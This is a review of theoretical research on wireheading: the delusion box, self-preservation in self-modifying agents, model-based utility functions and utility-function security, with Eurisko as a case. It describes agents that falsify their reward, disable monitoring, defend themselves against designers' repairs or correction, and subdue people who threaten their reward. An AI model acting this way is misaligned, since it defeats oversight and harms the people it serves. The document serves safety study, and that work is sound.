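The knowledge-seeking agent seeks histories with a low probability ρ(*h*), which is the total weight of all the programs that could have produced the history *h*. Each observation rules out the programs that would have produced something else, so the agent has learned a lot from a history with a low probability. If eight equally weighted programs remain, an experiment whose result fits only two of them cuts ρ(*h*) to a quarter of its value, while an experiment on which all eight agree leaves it unchanged. The agent therefore looks for observations it can't predict, whereas the prediction-seeking agent avoids them. Because only one distant step counts, it will accept predictable observations now if that lets it know more by then.

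### What the agents do with the delusion box

The delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent directly modify its own inputs. Ring and Orseau divide the world into an inner environment and the box, and every observation passes from the inner environment through the box before it reaches the agent. Each action has two parts, an ordinary act in the inner environment and a small program that the box runs on the incoming observation. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't know that its actions have two parts and must learn this from experience.

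The box stands for shortcuts that a capable agent might find in the real world, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward. Ring and Orseau also give a simpler example. If a designer rewards a robot for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, hoping that it will explore, the robot will soon learn to earn the reward by turning in circles.

Suppose a reinforcement-learning agent earns a reward of 0.6 per step for honest work, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The work is worth 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 6 in total. If the agent programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step, the box is worth 10, so the agent uses it. Raising the reward for honest work to 0.9 doesn't solve the problem, because the work is then worth 9 and the box is still worth 10. The box is also worth more under Ring and Orseau's own horizon, since over a hundred steps honest work at 0.6 brings 60 and the box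 brings 100.

Ring and Orseau calculate that an agent unsure whether the box exists will use it at the latest when it gives the box a probability above 1/(2 − *r̄*), where *r̄* is the average reward without it. With *r̄* at 0.6, this is about 71 per cent. The calculation assumes the worst case for the box: if there is no box, trying to use it earns nothing and ignoring it earns the maximum reward of 1. If ignoring the box instead earns 0.6 whether or not it exists, and a single attempt shows whether it exists, the agent risks only one step's reward, and the attempt is worthwhile once the probability passes 13 per cent.

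The goal-seeking agent has no reward to falsify, but it judges from its observations alone whether it has reached its goal. Suppose its goal is to receive a message confirming that a bridge is finished. Building the bridge takes ten steps, and the box can produce the message in three. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so under Ring and Orseau's formula, the agent prefers the box once it puts the probability that the box will work above 2⁻⁷, or 1 in 128.

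The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because inputs it writes itself are easy to predict. Each mistaken prediction rules out at least half of the remaining weight of possible environments. If the environments that contain a box have a combined weight of one in a thousand, the agent needs about ten mistakes to conclude that it is in one of them. If its actual environment has a weight of one in a billion, it needs about thirty mistakes to learn that environment fully. It therefore discovers the box long before it understands the world, and sets the box to produce a predictable sequence.

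Of the three agents, the reinforcement-learning agent has to overwrite only the reward and can leave the rest of each observation untouched. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who can still reason and perceive the world. The other two have to replace the observations, which blinds them. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) compares self-delusion to the behaviour of rats that pressed a bar in 1950s experiments to stimulate the reward centres of their own brains. The analogy is exact for an agent with a reward signal, but applying it to agents without one is an extrapolation.

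Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Ring and Orseau remark that it too would allow the agent to use the box. Using the box is an improvement by the agent's own utility function, so requiring a correct proof would not prevent it.

The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception. The box can show the agent only what the agent's own program has put there, so its output rules out only hypotheses that contain no box. To learn more, the agent has to look at the inner environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that it will not use the box "consistently", which still allows an occasional experiment. Their argument covers only an idealised version of the agent, which knows the true environment when it plans but still scores histories by a learner's beliefs. They say only that they expect the learning agent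 to behave similarly.

In 2013 Orseau gave MIRI a simpler explanation of why only the knowledge-seeking agent had resisted the delusion box. An agent can fake a reward, but it can't learn anything from inputs it faked, because it already knows what they contain. He suspected that knowledge-seeking was the only non-trivial utility function with this property. He also conceded that the 2011 agent worked only in deterministic environments. Where there is real randomness, it may treat noise as information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". Orseau thought one could fairly call this self-delusion, even though it doesn't require the box.

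In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proved that for some horizon functions the agent eventually explores its world optimally, but he told MIRI that this proof also concerned the deterministic case. His paper with Lattimore and Hutter extended the idea to all computable random environments, with a new agent that he said did not have the defect.

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, since it was the only one they considered that behaved as designed. Behaving as designed is a low standard for safety, because an agent that wants only to learn about its environment has no reason to benefit the people in it and might learn a great deal by experimenting on them.

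### Mortality and the survival agent

An agent that can rewrite its own program can also make itself unable to pursue its goals, a possibility Ring and Orseau call mortality. In the companion paper, the threat comes from the agent's own choices, and the test case is the Simpleton Gambit. An entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, describes the gambit as an offer of extremely high reward if the agent turns itself into something that can only repeat a default action. The environment can make this offer because it can read the agent's program and see whether the agent has complied.

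A utility maximiser accepts the offer, giving up its intelligence in exchange for maximum reward for ever. In the running example, honest work is worth 6 and the offer is worth 10, so the agent gains 4 units of utility. However, the agent may be wrong about the offer. If the offer is false and a simpleton earns nothing, accepting is worth 10 times the probability that the offer is real, so the agent accepts only if that probability is above 60 per cent. Accepting a false offer is a worse mistake than trying a non-existent box, which loses only one step's reward, because the agent no longer has the intelligence to change course.

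The offer would have to be different for each of the other agents. A goal-seeking agent would want a quicker route to its goal, and a prediction-seeking agent would want a world it could predict. A knowledge-seeking agent could be tempted only by information that it couldn't get by staying intelligent.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the environment can read and write the agent's code. The code is stored in the inner environment, but an infinitely fast computer outside the world runs it. At each step, the agent outputs a program for the box, an ordinary action and a new version of its own code. The environment returns an observation and the code that will run next, which may differ from the code the agent proposed.

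Ring and Orseau then introduce a fifth agent for comparison, the survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step where its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. It will stop exploring in some environments. Suppose it comes to believe that one of two actions deletes its program for a single step, after which the environment restores it. Once it gives this belief enough weight, it never tries that action again, so it will never find out if the environment later changes and the action becomes harmless or even useful.

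Ring and Orseau's main result about mortality is that, under fairly narrow conditions, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like the survival agent. The environment can change the agent into only one alternative, a simpleton that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero. The agent must also be able to keep receiving true information about the world alongside its false reward. The result covers the optimal agent that already knows its environment, but they think it reasonable to assume that the learning agent will come to match it.

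Under these conditions, the agent sets the box to give a reward of 1 as long as its code is intact. If the environment has changed its code, the simpleton acts instead and the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code has survived, so the two utility functions are the same.

An agent with a delusion box would still act to protect itself, which matters for safety. Suppose the agent collects a reward of 1 per step and faces a 1 per cent risk at each step of being turned into a simpleton. Its future is then worth about 9.2, and removing the risk would bring it back to 10. An honest worker under the same threat also has a reason to protect itself, but it loses 0.6 in reward for each step it spends on defence. The deluded agent gets its 1 whatever it does in the world, so it can devote every action to defence, and it has a reason to defend itself against designers who try to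 repair it.

If the designers had more than about a 7.4 per cent chance at each step of catching the agent in its box and shutting it down, honest work would be worth more to it than delusion. Ring and Orseau's model excludes this deterrent because they assume, for simplicity, that the inner environment can't see the box's program. Even without that assumption, an agent that could disable the monitoring would have an incentive to do so first.

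The results for the other mortal agents are less definite. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. It might also pursue its goal honestly, unless that looked more dangerous than the box. Ring and Orseau expect the outcome to depend on the goal.

The prediction-seeking agent behaves much like the survival agent in a special case where the simpleton lets the true observations through, because these would bring many prediction errors. It faces what Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma", since it needs information to stay alive but makes mistakes in getting it.

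The knowledge-seeking agent must also survive to learn, and Ring and Orseau describe it as more timid under threat, but they argue that it never becomes a mere survival agent. Their argument uses a related agent that scores 1 whenever an observation surprises it. Only an intact agent can be surprised, but staying intact does not guarantee a surprise, so the agent has to keep looking for one.

The same reinforcement-learning agent gives up its mind in the Simpleton Gambit but defends it above all else in the survival result. Its choices differ only because the simpleton receives the highest reward in the gambit and zero, the lowest reward, in the survival argument.

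Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), who worked at ANU, found a similar sensitivity using a different definition of death. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and they interpreted the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They found that shifting the range of rewards can radically change the agent's behaviour. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and death brings 0 for ever, death is the worst outcome, but if designers shift the range to run from −1 to 0, death becomes the best outcome because it still brings 0.

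### How far the results reach

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" rather than theorems and support them with "arguments", giving proofs where they could find them. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard agrees that their arguments about the delusion box, though written in formal terms, are not complete proofs. He also points out that the arguments hold for any belief ρ, so the problem does not come from the particular way AIXI forms its beliefs. He proposed changing the utility function, and argued that an agent whose utility depends on its model of the world will leave the box alone.

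Two of their arguments are also in tension. To show that an agent uses the box, they assume it has explored enough to be as confident as necessary that the box exists. To show that the survival agent stops exploring, they borrow a proof technique that Orseau had used to show the same of AIXI. An agent that stops exploring too early may never discover the box and may keep doing honest work for the rest of its life. In the running example, this happens to any agent that never raises its estimate above 13 per cent. The claim that AIXI-like agents will delude themselves therefore depends on what they happen to learn.

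A larger limitation is that no computer can run any of these agents. Ring and Orseau chose them because only such agents are guaranteed to find the best strategy, which makes them useful for thinking about the limits of real ones. The results suggest that greater intelligence will not cure the fault, since the ideal agent has it. They do not show how intelligent a real machine would have to be before it found such a shortcut, or whether training would produce a machine that plans to maximise a reward signal.

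Idealised models of agents can also make self-modification look safer than it is. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concluded that the option to self-modify is harmless if the agent foresees the consequences of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) showed that this conclusion fails for agents with bounded rationality. If an agent makes mistakes, self-modification can cause its performance to deteriorate exponentially, and it can gradually lose goals that were right at the start.

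Majha, Sarkar and Zagami took a more practical approach in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (2019). They started from AIXI and defined a series of agents, each less separate from its environment than the last. They then identified how each one could wirehead and supported the analysis with experiments.

### Yudkowsky's earlier argument

Ring and Orseau's central idea about reinforcement-learning agents, that they would go after their own reward, was not new. According to LessWrong's entry on the delusion box, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users couldn't rely on rewards to train it. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* credits Hutter himself with discussing the possibility that agents might maximise reward by corrupting its source in the environment.

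The two arguments differ slightly in where the fault occurs. Yudkowsky's AIXI takes control of the channel through which people reward it, which may bring it into conflict with them at once. Ring and Orseau's agent changes the signal just before receiving it, and conflict arises only when something threatens the agent or the box.

Ring and Orseau generalised the argument and stated its conditions. They showed that removing the reward signal does not solve the problem, since agents that pursue goals or predictions also delude themselves. They estimated how confident an agent has to be before it uses the delusion box, and found an agent that resists it. They also connected self-delusion with self-preservation, a connection that the LessWrong entry does not attribute to Yudkowsky.

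According to LessWrong's *The Problem with AIXI*, Yudkowsky also objected that all of AIXI's hypotheses put the agent's mind outside the world. Orseau and Ring set out to remove this separation. Orseau told MIRI that this was an obvious thing to do and that, as far as they knew, nobody had done it before from their point of view. His claim is about a mathematical framework, so it is compatible with Yudkowsky having made the criticism earlier.

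### Unreliable memory and embedded intelligence

In the 2011 papers, a computer outside the world runs the agent, and the agent has perfect memory. Orseau and Ring dropped these assumptions in 2012.

In *Memory issues of intelligent agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring let the environment alter the agent's record of its own history. They found that the best policy in this setting may have to be random. A plausible reason is that an environment that can wipe the agent's memory can repeatedly put it back in the same state. A deterministic agent will then make the same choice every time, while an agent that chooses at random will eventually try something else. They also found that it is difficult to guarantee that memories are trustworthy, even with infinite computing power, since the agent's only evidence about the past is a record that may have been edited.

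In *Space-time embedded intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring proposed what they described as the first formal measure of intelligence for agents that are fully part of their environment. It combines and extends Shane Legg's universal intelligence and Stuart Russell's bounded optimality. Universal intelligence measures how well an agent performs across all computable environments, but ignores the time and memory the agent needs. Bounded optimality is about finding the best program that a given machine can run, but it leaves the machine outside the world in which the program acts. In the new measure, the environment computes the agent, can modify it, and limits its time and space. An agent that thinks too long does worse because the environment keeps changing in the meantime.

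Some people objected that the framework was too general and lost the essence of agency, which is dealing with inputs and outputs. Orseau replied that one can define even a stone in those terms, as something that ignores its inputs and keeps its output constant. He added that an artificial intelligence might copy itself or split itself across many computers and robots, and then nobody could say where the agent ended. To those who found the framework too hard to work with, he replied that the difficulty came from the real world, not the framework.

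He meant the framework to be closer to reality than the textbook model, and thought it useful at least as a reminder of how much that model leaves out. He doubted that it mattered much for applied machine learning but thought it very important for research on general intelligence. He expected future systems to face a huge number of attempts to break into them and alter them, and thought both the systems and their designers should be aware of the danger.

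The framework defines the best embedded agent without explaining how such an agent could reason about itself. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) studied this question at MIRI, using a similar model, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their agents approve a change to themselves only if they can prove that the change meets a set standard. If an agent's rules for reasoning about its successors are too powerful, they become inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad changes, but if they are too weak, it can't approve even obviously good ones.

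## Hibbard's utility functions defined over a model of the world

Ring and Orseau's agents choose the delusion box because their utility depends on what they observe. In Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions*, published as a journal article in 2012, the agent still maximises utility, but it infers a model of its environment and computes its utility from the state of that model.

Hibbard arrived at the idea by introspection. As he wrote, his dogs were out of sight, but he was confident they were in the kitchen, and he believed they were resting because he couldn't hear them. He cared about their happiness and judged it from these beliefs. When he watched a film, he didn't revise his picture of the real world, because he knew films are make-believe. Someone who cares about the dogs themselves has a reason to avoid delusions that would distort his knowledge of them.

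### Utility in two steps

The agent first looks for the single program that best explains its history. It scores each program by multiplying the probability that the program would produce the history by a prior weight that, like AIXI's, favours short programs. Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 produces this sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.128, and a program that tosses a fair coin does so with probability 0.125. The agent chooses the coin program if it is even one bit shorter. After 300 observations in the same proportions, the first program is about eleven times as likely to have produced them, so the agent chooses it even if it is three bits longer.

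The winning program, *q*, has internal variables that the agent may never observe. The history *h* usually leaves several possible sequences of values for them. A function *u*₀ gives each such sequence, *z*, a utility, and the utility of the history is the average over all of them, weighted by their probability under the model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u₀(h, z)

If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the dogs being content, and contentment is worth 1 and anything else 0, the utility is 0.9.

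The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned the model, so they can't refer to the model's variables by name. Hibbard instead has them write a description, called a specification, that the agent later matches to something in its model. In one of his examples, the function equals 1 when John Smith is healthy, and text, images and other recordings would identify John Smith. The agent only tries to learn during an initial training period, then switches to its permanent utility function. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) suggests that training could use the utility function of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent.

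The specification may match nothing in the model, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. The method therefore works only where designers already know something about the environment. Hibbard thought they would have this knowledge for agents built to act in the physical world. He added that it would be hard to define any good utility function for a completely unknown environment.

In the running example, honest work was worth 6 and the delusion box 10. Suppose instead that utility depends on the modelled world, which is worth 0.6 a step while the agent works and 0.1 a step while it sits in the box. Work is then still worth 6, but the box is worth only 1.

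The agent isn't fooled by the box's display because its history contains its actions as well as its observations. Under the model, an observation is evidence about the world only if some states of the world make it more likely than others. Once the agent has switched on the box, it will see whatever it told the box to show, regardless of the state of the world, so the faked observation leaves the probabilities of the hidden states unchanged. Hibbard points out that a utility function that ignored actions could not account for this.

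### Two small worlds

Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples. In the first, the world consists of three true-or-false variables, *s*, *r* and *v*. At each step, *r* takes the previous value of *s*, and *v* takes the previous value of *r*. *s* becomes true if exactly one of *r* and *v* was true at the previous step, and false otherwise, except that one time in a hundred this result is reversed. The agent's two displays show *s* and *v* but not *r*. Its actions are a switch that turns on the delusion box, two settings for what the box displays, and a guess. None of these actions affects the three variables. The agent's utility is 1 when the guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed" and 0 otherwise.

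During training the agent has to discover that *r* exists. Apart from occasional errors, the displays cycle through seven patterns. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so they can't record a position in that cycle. If the agent turns on the box for a few steps and then turns it off, the cycle has usually advanced as if the box had stayed off. Something outside the displays must therefore be storing the position. Hibbard wrote a short program that tried all 1,458 combinations of the simplest kind of rule, and only the true rule fitted the displays. He presents this as an argument and not a proof, because coincidences could still teach the agent a wrong model, though this becomes very unlikely with long training.

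With the box off, the agent can infer *r*. Hibbard writes in his book that it will be right in 99 per cent of steps, but his equations allow it to be right every time, because the current value of *r* is always the previous value of *s*, which the agent has just seen. With the box on, the agent has to extrapolate the cycle from memory, and each step adds another chance that an error has broken the pattern. Its guess is right with probability 0.99 after one step with the box on and about 0.66 after a hundred, and eventually it is no better than a coin toss. The first step makes the guess only slightly less reliable, but the box has no benefit for the agent, so the agent leaves it off.

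In the second example, the utility depends on a variable *s* that the agent can see. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 when its previous guess matches the current value of *s*. It can be certain of three guesses in four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875. In the box it never sees *s* and averages 0.5.

A small change would make this utility function unsound. If it depended on the display instead of on *s*, the agent could set the box to repeat its own last guess and score 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, honest guessing has a value of 8.75 under either utility function, while using the box has a value of 10 if utility depends on the display and 5 if it depends on *s*. Hibbard's specification, "the environment variable that is observed", gives the right behaviour only because the agent matches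 it to *s*. The agent can tell *s* from the display by overwriting the display for a step or two and finding that the old value returns.

### How general the argument is

Hibbard admits that he demonstrates the method by examples and does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents. He does argue more generally that an agent with a model-based utility function must estimate the hidden state accurately to get a high score, and must therefore keep observing.

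This fits his examples well because both agents gain utility by guessing correctly. It fits less well when the utility function is about John Smith's health. The expected utility is then the probability that he is healthy, and looking at him does not raise this on average unless the agent can act on what it sees, for instance by calling a doctor. The more modest point that holds in general is that an agent that values his health gains nothing by using the box, because the box changes the picture of him without changing his health.

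Hibbard recognised that an agent would no longer need to observe a deterministic environment once it had learned an accurate model, because it could then predict everything. In the first example, without the one-in-a-hundred errors, the agent could spend the rest of its life in the box and still guess correctly every time. It would be indifferent to the box, not attracted to it. Hibbard did not think this mattered in practice, since he took the universe to be fundamentally random.

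The approach also requires an accurate model. In his 2013 note on wireheading, Hibbard answers this objection by arguing that agents with inaccurate models will have more serious and much simpler failures anyway. He says that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

The answer is reasonable for random errors, but an agent that maximises utility looks for the actions that its model rates most highly, and some of these will be actions that the model overrates. In the running example, suppose the agent is unsure whether a screen shows the real world or is a delusion box. Choosing the screen is worth 10 if the pleasant scene on it is real, and 1 if it is not, because the agent has neglected the real world. The agent will prefer the screen to honest work once it gives the scene more than a 56 per cent probability of being real. Hibbard's agents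 avoid this mistake because their box has its own switch, which they have tried out in training. A real machine might find a distorted source of information that it has never been able to test.

### Everitt and Hutter's objection

Four years later, Everitt and Hutter (2016) wrote in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that Hibbard "argues convincingly" that an agent maximising a utility function over states of the world does not wirehead. In an appendix, however, they gave a short formal version of the argument and identified a condition it needs.

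They divide the state of the world into the delusion, which is how the agent's sensors transform the reward signal, and the inner state, which is everything else, such as the position on a chessboard. If utility depends only on the inner state, the delusion cancels out of the calculation of expected utility, and the agent has no incentive to tamper with its sensors. A chess program that assigns high utility to winning positions, for example, has an incentive to reach those positions on the board.

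But the sensors are part of the world too, so a utility function over states can depend on them. In Everitt and Hutter's example, the undistorted reward *u*′(*s*) is 1 if the agent has won a game in state *s* and −1 if it has lost. The sensors alter this reward by a function *d*, which is itself part of the state, and the agent's utility is the result, *d*(*u*′(*s*)). If the agent loses but has rigged its sensors to always report 1, its utility is 1. This utility function is defined over states of the world, yet it "strongly endorses self-delusion".

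Everitt and Hutter report in a footnote that Hibbard replied to them privately that his model-based utility functions were "different in spirit" from the ones in their theorem. They add only that a similar argument against wireheading seems to apply to both.

Hibbard's agent has to learn its model and match a description to it, and its utility can depend on its actions, while Everitt and Hutter apply a function to a state that they have already divided into its parts. These differences do not answer the objection, because a delusion can enter at the matching step. As the second example shows, the same words could refer to either *s* or the display. If designers specify something downstream of the box, such as a high reading on the agent's own reward sensor, an excellent model will only help the agent find the box.

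Only a conditional part of Hibbard's proposal survives. If an agent's utility depends only on things the delusion box cannot alter, the agent has no incentive to use the box, however intelligent it is. Everitt and Hutter describe the proof as immediate, but the result matters because it counts against Orseau's suspicion that only knowledge-seeking agents resist the box.

The result also holds up under small errors. Everitt and Hutter show that if tampering can change the utility of a state by at most a small amount, it can change the expected utility of a single action by at most that amount. In the running example, honest work is worth 0.5 more per step than the box, so tampering would have to add more than half of the utility scale for the agent to prefer it.

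Writing a utility function that meets the condition remains difficult. Everitt and Hutter regard specifying the function by hand as the main drawback of Hibbard's approach, especially for vague aims such as human happiness, or when the agent represents the world in a form its designers can't read, as a neural network does. They propose that the agent learn the function from rewards. This brings back a form of the problem, because a utility function that simply counts the received reward is consistent with every reward the agent receives, tampered with or not, so no such evidence can rule it out. They suggest the agent might give such functions so little weight at the start that they have no practical effect.

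### Agents that keep their goals

Hibbard argued in the same 2012 paper that an agent with no use for the box would also not rewrite its utility function to give 1 to everything, which might have the same effect. He considered an agent that chooses, at each step, both an action and the policy it will follow afterwards. It evaluates each choice by its present utility function, even if the new policy would pursue something else. He proved that the best such agent always keeps its present policy.

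The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that switching to another policy were strictly better. Then the new policy would have to do better than the old one after some next observation. But by definition, the old policy makes the best available choice after every observation, including the choice of which policy to adopt, so no policy can do better.

In the running example, an agent that rewrote its utility function would have no further reason to work. Its present function assigns 1 to the resulting neglected world and 6 to continued work, so the agent does not rewrite it. Hibbard compares this with his own reasons for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. The drug would change his motives so that he no longer valued his health or his relations with his wife, both of which he values now.

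The result depends on three assumptions: the discount factor is constant, the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, and the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The second assumption rules out the Simpleton Gambit, so Hibbard's result does not contradict Orseau and Ring's.

The proof applies to any utility function, whether or not it depends on a model, so a reinforcement-learning agent would also refuse to change its goal. It would still keep using the delusion box, which changes its inputs but not its goal. An agent therefore needs resistance to self-delusion as well as a stable goal.

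Anja Heinisch worked on the same questions as a visiting fellow of the Singularity Institute. Her 2012 *Universal agents and utility functions* replaced AIXI's rewards with a utility function. To show what can go wrong with rewards, she described a man called Bob who rewards the agent by pressing a button. A clever enough AIXI could threaten or deceive Bob, or have someone else press the button. She thought defining a utility function was strictly safer than supplying rewards, but also strictly harder, because the designers have to know the function in advance. A reader objected that the agent still has only its sensory data to tell real utility from apparent utility. Hibbard's learned model is an attempt to deal with this difficulty.

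Heinisch cited Hibbard's result on self-modification and then asked what an agent should do if its utility function will change anyway. She compared three agents. The first assumes it will keep its present goals, the second values each future step by the goals it will have then, and the third judges everything by its final goals. She preferred the second, although she expected it to accept the Simpleton Gambit if the future gain was large enough, and she invited readers to find flaws in it. One reader replied that such an agent would steer itself towards goals that are easy to satisfy.

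Another reader gave an example in which an agent chooses between A and B twice. By its present goals, choosing A twice is worth 10, B twice is worth 1, B then A is worth 0, and A then B is worth −1. Between the choices, a program will change the agent's goals so that A then B is worth 10 and A twice is worth −1. An agent that ignores the coming change starts with A, and its altered successor chooses B, which is the worst outcome by the original goals. An agent that foresees the change but still judges by its present goals starts with B, and its successor chooses B again, for a value of 1. A reader proposed an agent of this fourth kind, which would refuse the Simpleton Gambit. After some confusion over the formulas, Heinisch said she liked it.

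In 2016 Everitt and three colleagues at ANU formally defined much the same agent and called it "realistic". They called an agent that ignores the effect of self-modification on its own later behaviour "ignorant". They also showed that Hibbard had proved only that one of the best policies never modifies itself, not that all of them avoid it. His result holds even for ignorant agents. Such an agent sees a harmful change as neither a gain nor a loss, so only Hibbard's third assumption, that it changes nothing without a strict improvement, keeps it from damaging itself by accident. Everitt and his colleagues concluded without that assumption that self-modification is harmless for a realistic agent, and their result covers every optimal policy, at least in the situations the agent actually reaches.

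The same stability becomes a problem if designers specify the initial utility function wrongly because, as Everitt and his colleagues note, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. Hibbard's book describes a related problem in his own design. A utility function computed from a learned model only approximates what the designers meant, so the agent should update it as it learns more about the world. But an agent that maximises the present version may calculate that it would do better by deleting the updates. Hibbard's two-stage design for learning human values was his first attempt to prevent this.

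## Yampolskiy's treatment of wireheading as a security problem

Hibbard tried to design an agent with no motive to interfere with its own utility. Roman Yampolskiy treated the problem as one of computer security, asking how designers could protect a machine's utility function from anyone able to alter it, including the machine itself. His *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) surveys the ways such a function might fail and the defences various writers had proposed. It concludes that wireheading "remains an unsolved problem" in rational, self-improving machines above a certain capacity, although many people believed such machines would choose not to wirehead.

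### Rats, counterfeiters and exam cheats

The word "wireheading" comes from rat experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. Hibbard compared self-delusion to these experiments. The rats pressed a lever without rest and would cross an electrified grid to reach it. They lost all interest in food, water, sleep and sex, and died early. Other researchers later did similar experiments on people.

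Yampolskiy, following Steve Omohundro, found the same pattern in ordinary life, where people get a reward while skipping the behaviour it was meant to promote. Money is supposed to measure the value of goods and services, but counterfeiters create it without producing either. Students bribe teachers, copy assignments or break into school computers to change their grades. Companies and authors pay for favourable reviews. Contraception separates the pleasure of sex from the reproduction it evolved to encourage.

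Yampolskiy's examples of academic cheating mix two different faults. A student who copies an essay exploits the teacher's inability to spot the copy but leaves the grading system alone, while a student who changes a grade in the school's computer tampers with the record itself. A better exam would stop only the copier. Both students also differ from the wireheaded rat, because they want the grade for what it will get them, and it misleads the employer.

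### Eurisko

Yampolskiy wrote that examples of wireheading by machines were very rare because existing systems had limited capabilities. He gave two, both from Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University. As Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983), the program looked for new concepts in fields ranging from set theory to circuit design, and for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. Every concept and rule had a worth between 0 and 1000, which rose or fell with its usefulness. Lenat stored the rules in the same form as everything else, so rules could examine, change and create other rules, including the ones by which the program judged its own success.

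In the first case, Lenat would leave Eurisko running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. During the night it had changed its rules of judgement so that making no errors counted as much as making productive discoveries. Doing nothing avoids errors, so Eurisko did nothing until morning. Yampolskiy cites Lenat's 1983 article for this story, but the article does not contain it. It does describe how Lenat let the program run all night and weeded out bad heuristics each morning, which is consistent with the story but does not confirm it.

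Lenat documents the second case. One of the first heuristics Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached nearly the highest possible worth, and he could not see why. He monitored it and found that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Yampolskiy quotes Omohundro's version, which calls it a "parasite" rule. Lenat found this kind of trick particularly difficult to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code and could reach any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the system could not modify it.

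Eurisko lowered its standard in the first case, while in the second the standard stayed the same and a rule falsified the records. Neither case contradicts Hibbard's proof that an agent will keep its goals if it judges every change by its present utility function. Lenat describes no step at which Eurisko forecast how a change to its standards would affect its work. The cases show what can happen when a self-modifying program does not make such forecasts.

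The same article contains a third example that Yampolskiy did not use. Eurisko designed a fleet of spaceships for a national tournament of the war game *Traveller*, whose rules for designing fleets ran to more than a hundred pages. It won in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. Many of its best ideas exploited loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. Lenat was happy with this because he wanted to win the tournament, though he doubted that much of what the program found would apply to real ships. Eurisko exploited badly written rules without tampering with the game's scoring, which worked as written.

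### How a more capable machine might fail

Yampolskiy expected worse from machines that could redesign themselves, and collected eight scenarios from papers and online discussions. Several would make a machine useless. It might simulate presses of its own reward button, or replace a difficult goal with something that would happen anyway. It might give itself a million points for an act that used to earn one, which would also distort the value of that act relative to all the others. Or it might keep repeating a simple action that brings an immediate reward, like the scripts that collect points in online games, and never reach its real goal. Yampolskiy remarked that if all capable machines ended up this way, nobody would have a reason to pay for them.

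Other scenarios endanger people. A machine maximizing a number in its memory might convert all available matter into memory to hold a larger one. It might kill or subdue people because they could interrupt its reward. A machine meant to make people happy might redesign them to be content with the world as it is, which could be easier than improving the world. If designers tried to punish a machine by deducting points, it might defend itself against them.

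The remaining scenario, an "ontological crisis", bears directly on Hibbard's proposal. A machine's goal refers to things in its model of the world, and may stop making sense when the machine learns that the model was wrong. Hibbard's agent has to match a description such as "John Smith" to something in its learned model, so it has to make the match again when it gets a new model. Yampolskiy adds that a clever agent might change its model on purpose to disable part of its reward mechanism.

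### The proposed defences

The survey reviews nine defences, starting with Lenat's protected code. Yampolskiy thought that designers could probably secure any machine below human intelligence by hiding, encrypting or hardwiring its reward function. He noted that people and animals similarly have no direct access to their genes or nerve cells. But he thought a superintelligent machine would probably break the protection or find someone else to break it. If it realised that its designers had restricted it, it might try to influence them by any means necessary. The restriction might also make the machine less capable than an unrestricted rival.

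Designers could let the machine edit its reward function and restore the original after a short time, but Yampolskiy notes that the machine could wirehead permanently by making one temporary edit after another. Designers could also build in a revulsion against such edits, an idea he took from Tim Tyler's online essays. He says only that this has much the same shortcomings as making the function inaccessible, which seems to dismiss the idea too quickly. An inaccessible function leaves the machine's motives unchanged, but a revulsion changes them, so the machine would look for a way around it only if the designers had described the forbidden edits too narrowly.

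Yampolskiy also dismisses utility indifference too quickly. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute proposed this method in 2010. Designers adjust the reward function so that the machine expects the same utility whether or not a certain event happens. Suppose a machine values its present work at 6 and a change of goal at 10. If the designers deduct 4 whenever the goal changes, the machine gains nothing from the change. Yampolskiy objects that a machine could bypass this through indirect actions or other agents, but it would have a reason to do so only if the deduction failed to cover those routes. A clearer weakness is that an indifferent machine also has no reason to prevent a change that an accident or an attacker might cause.

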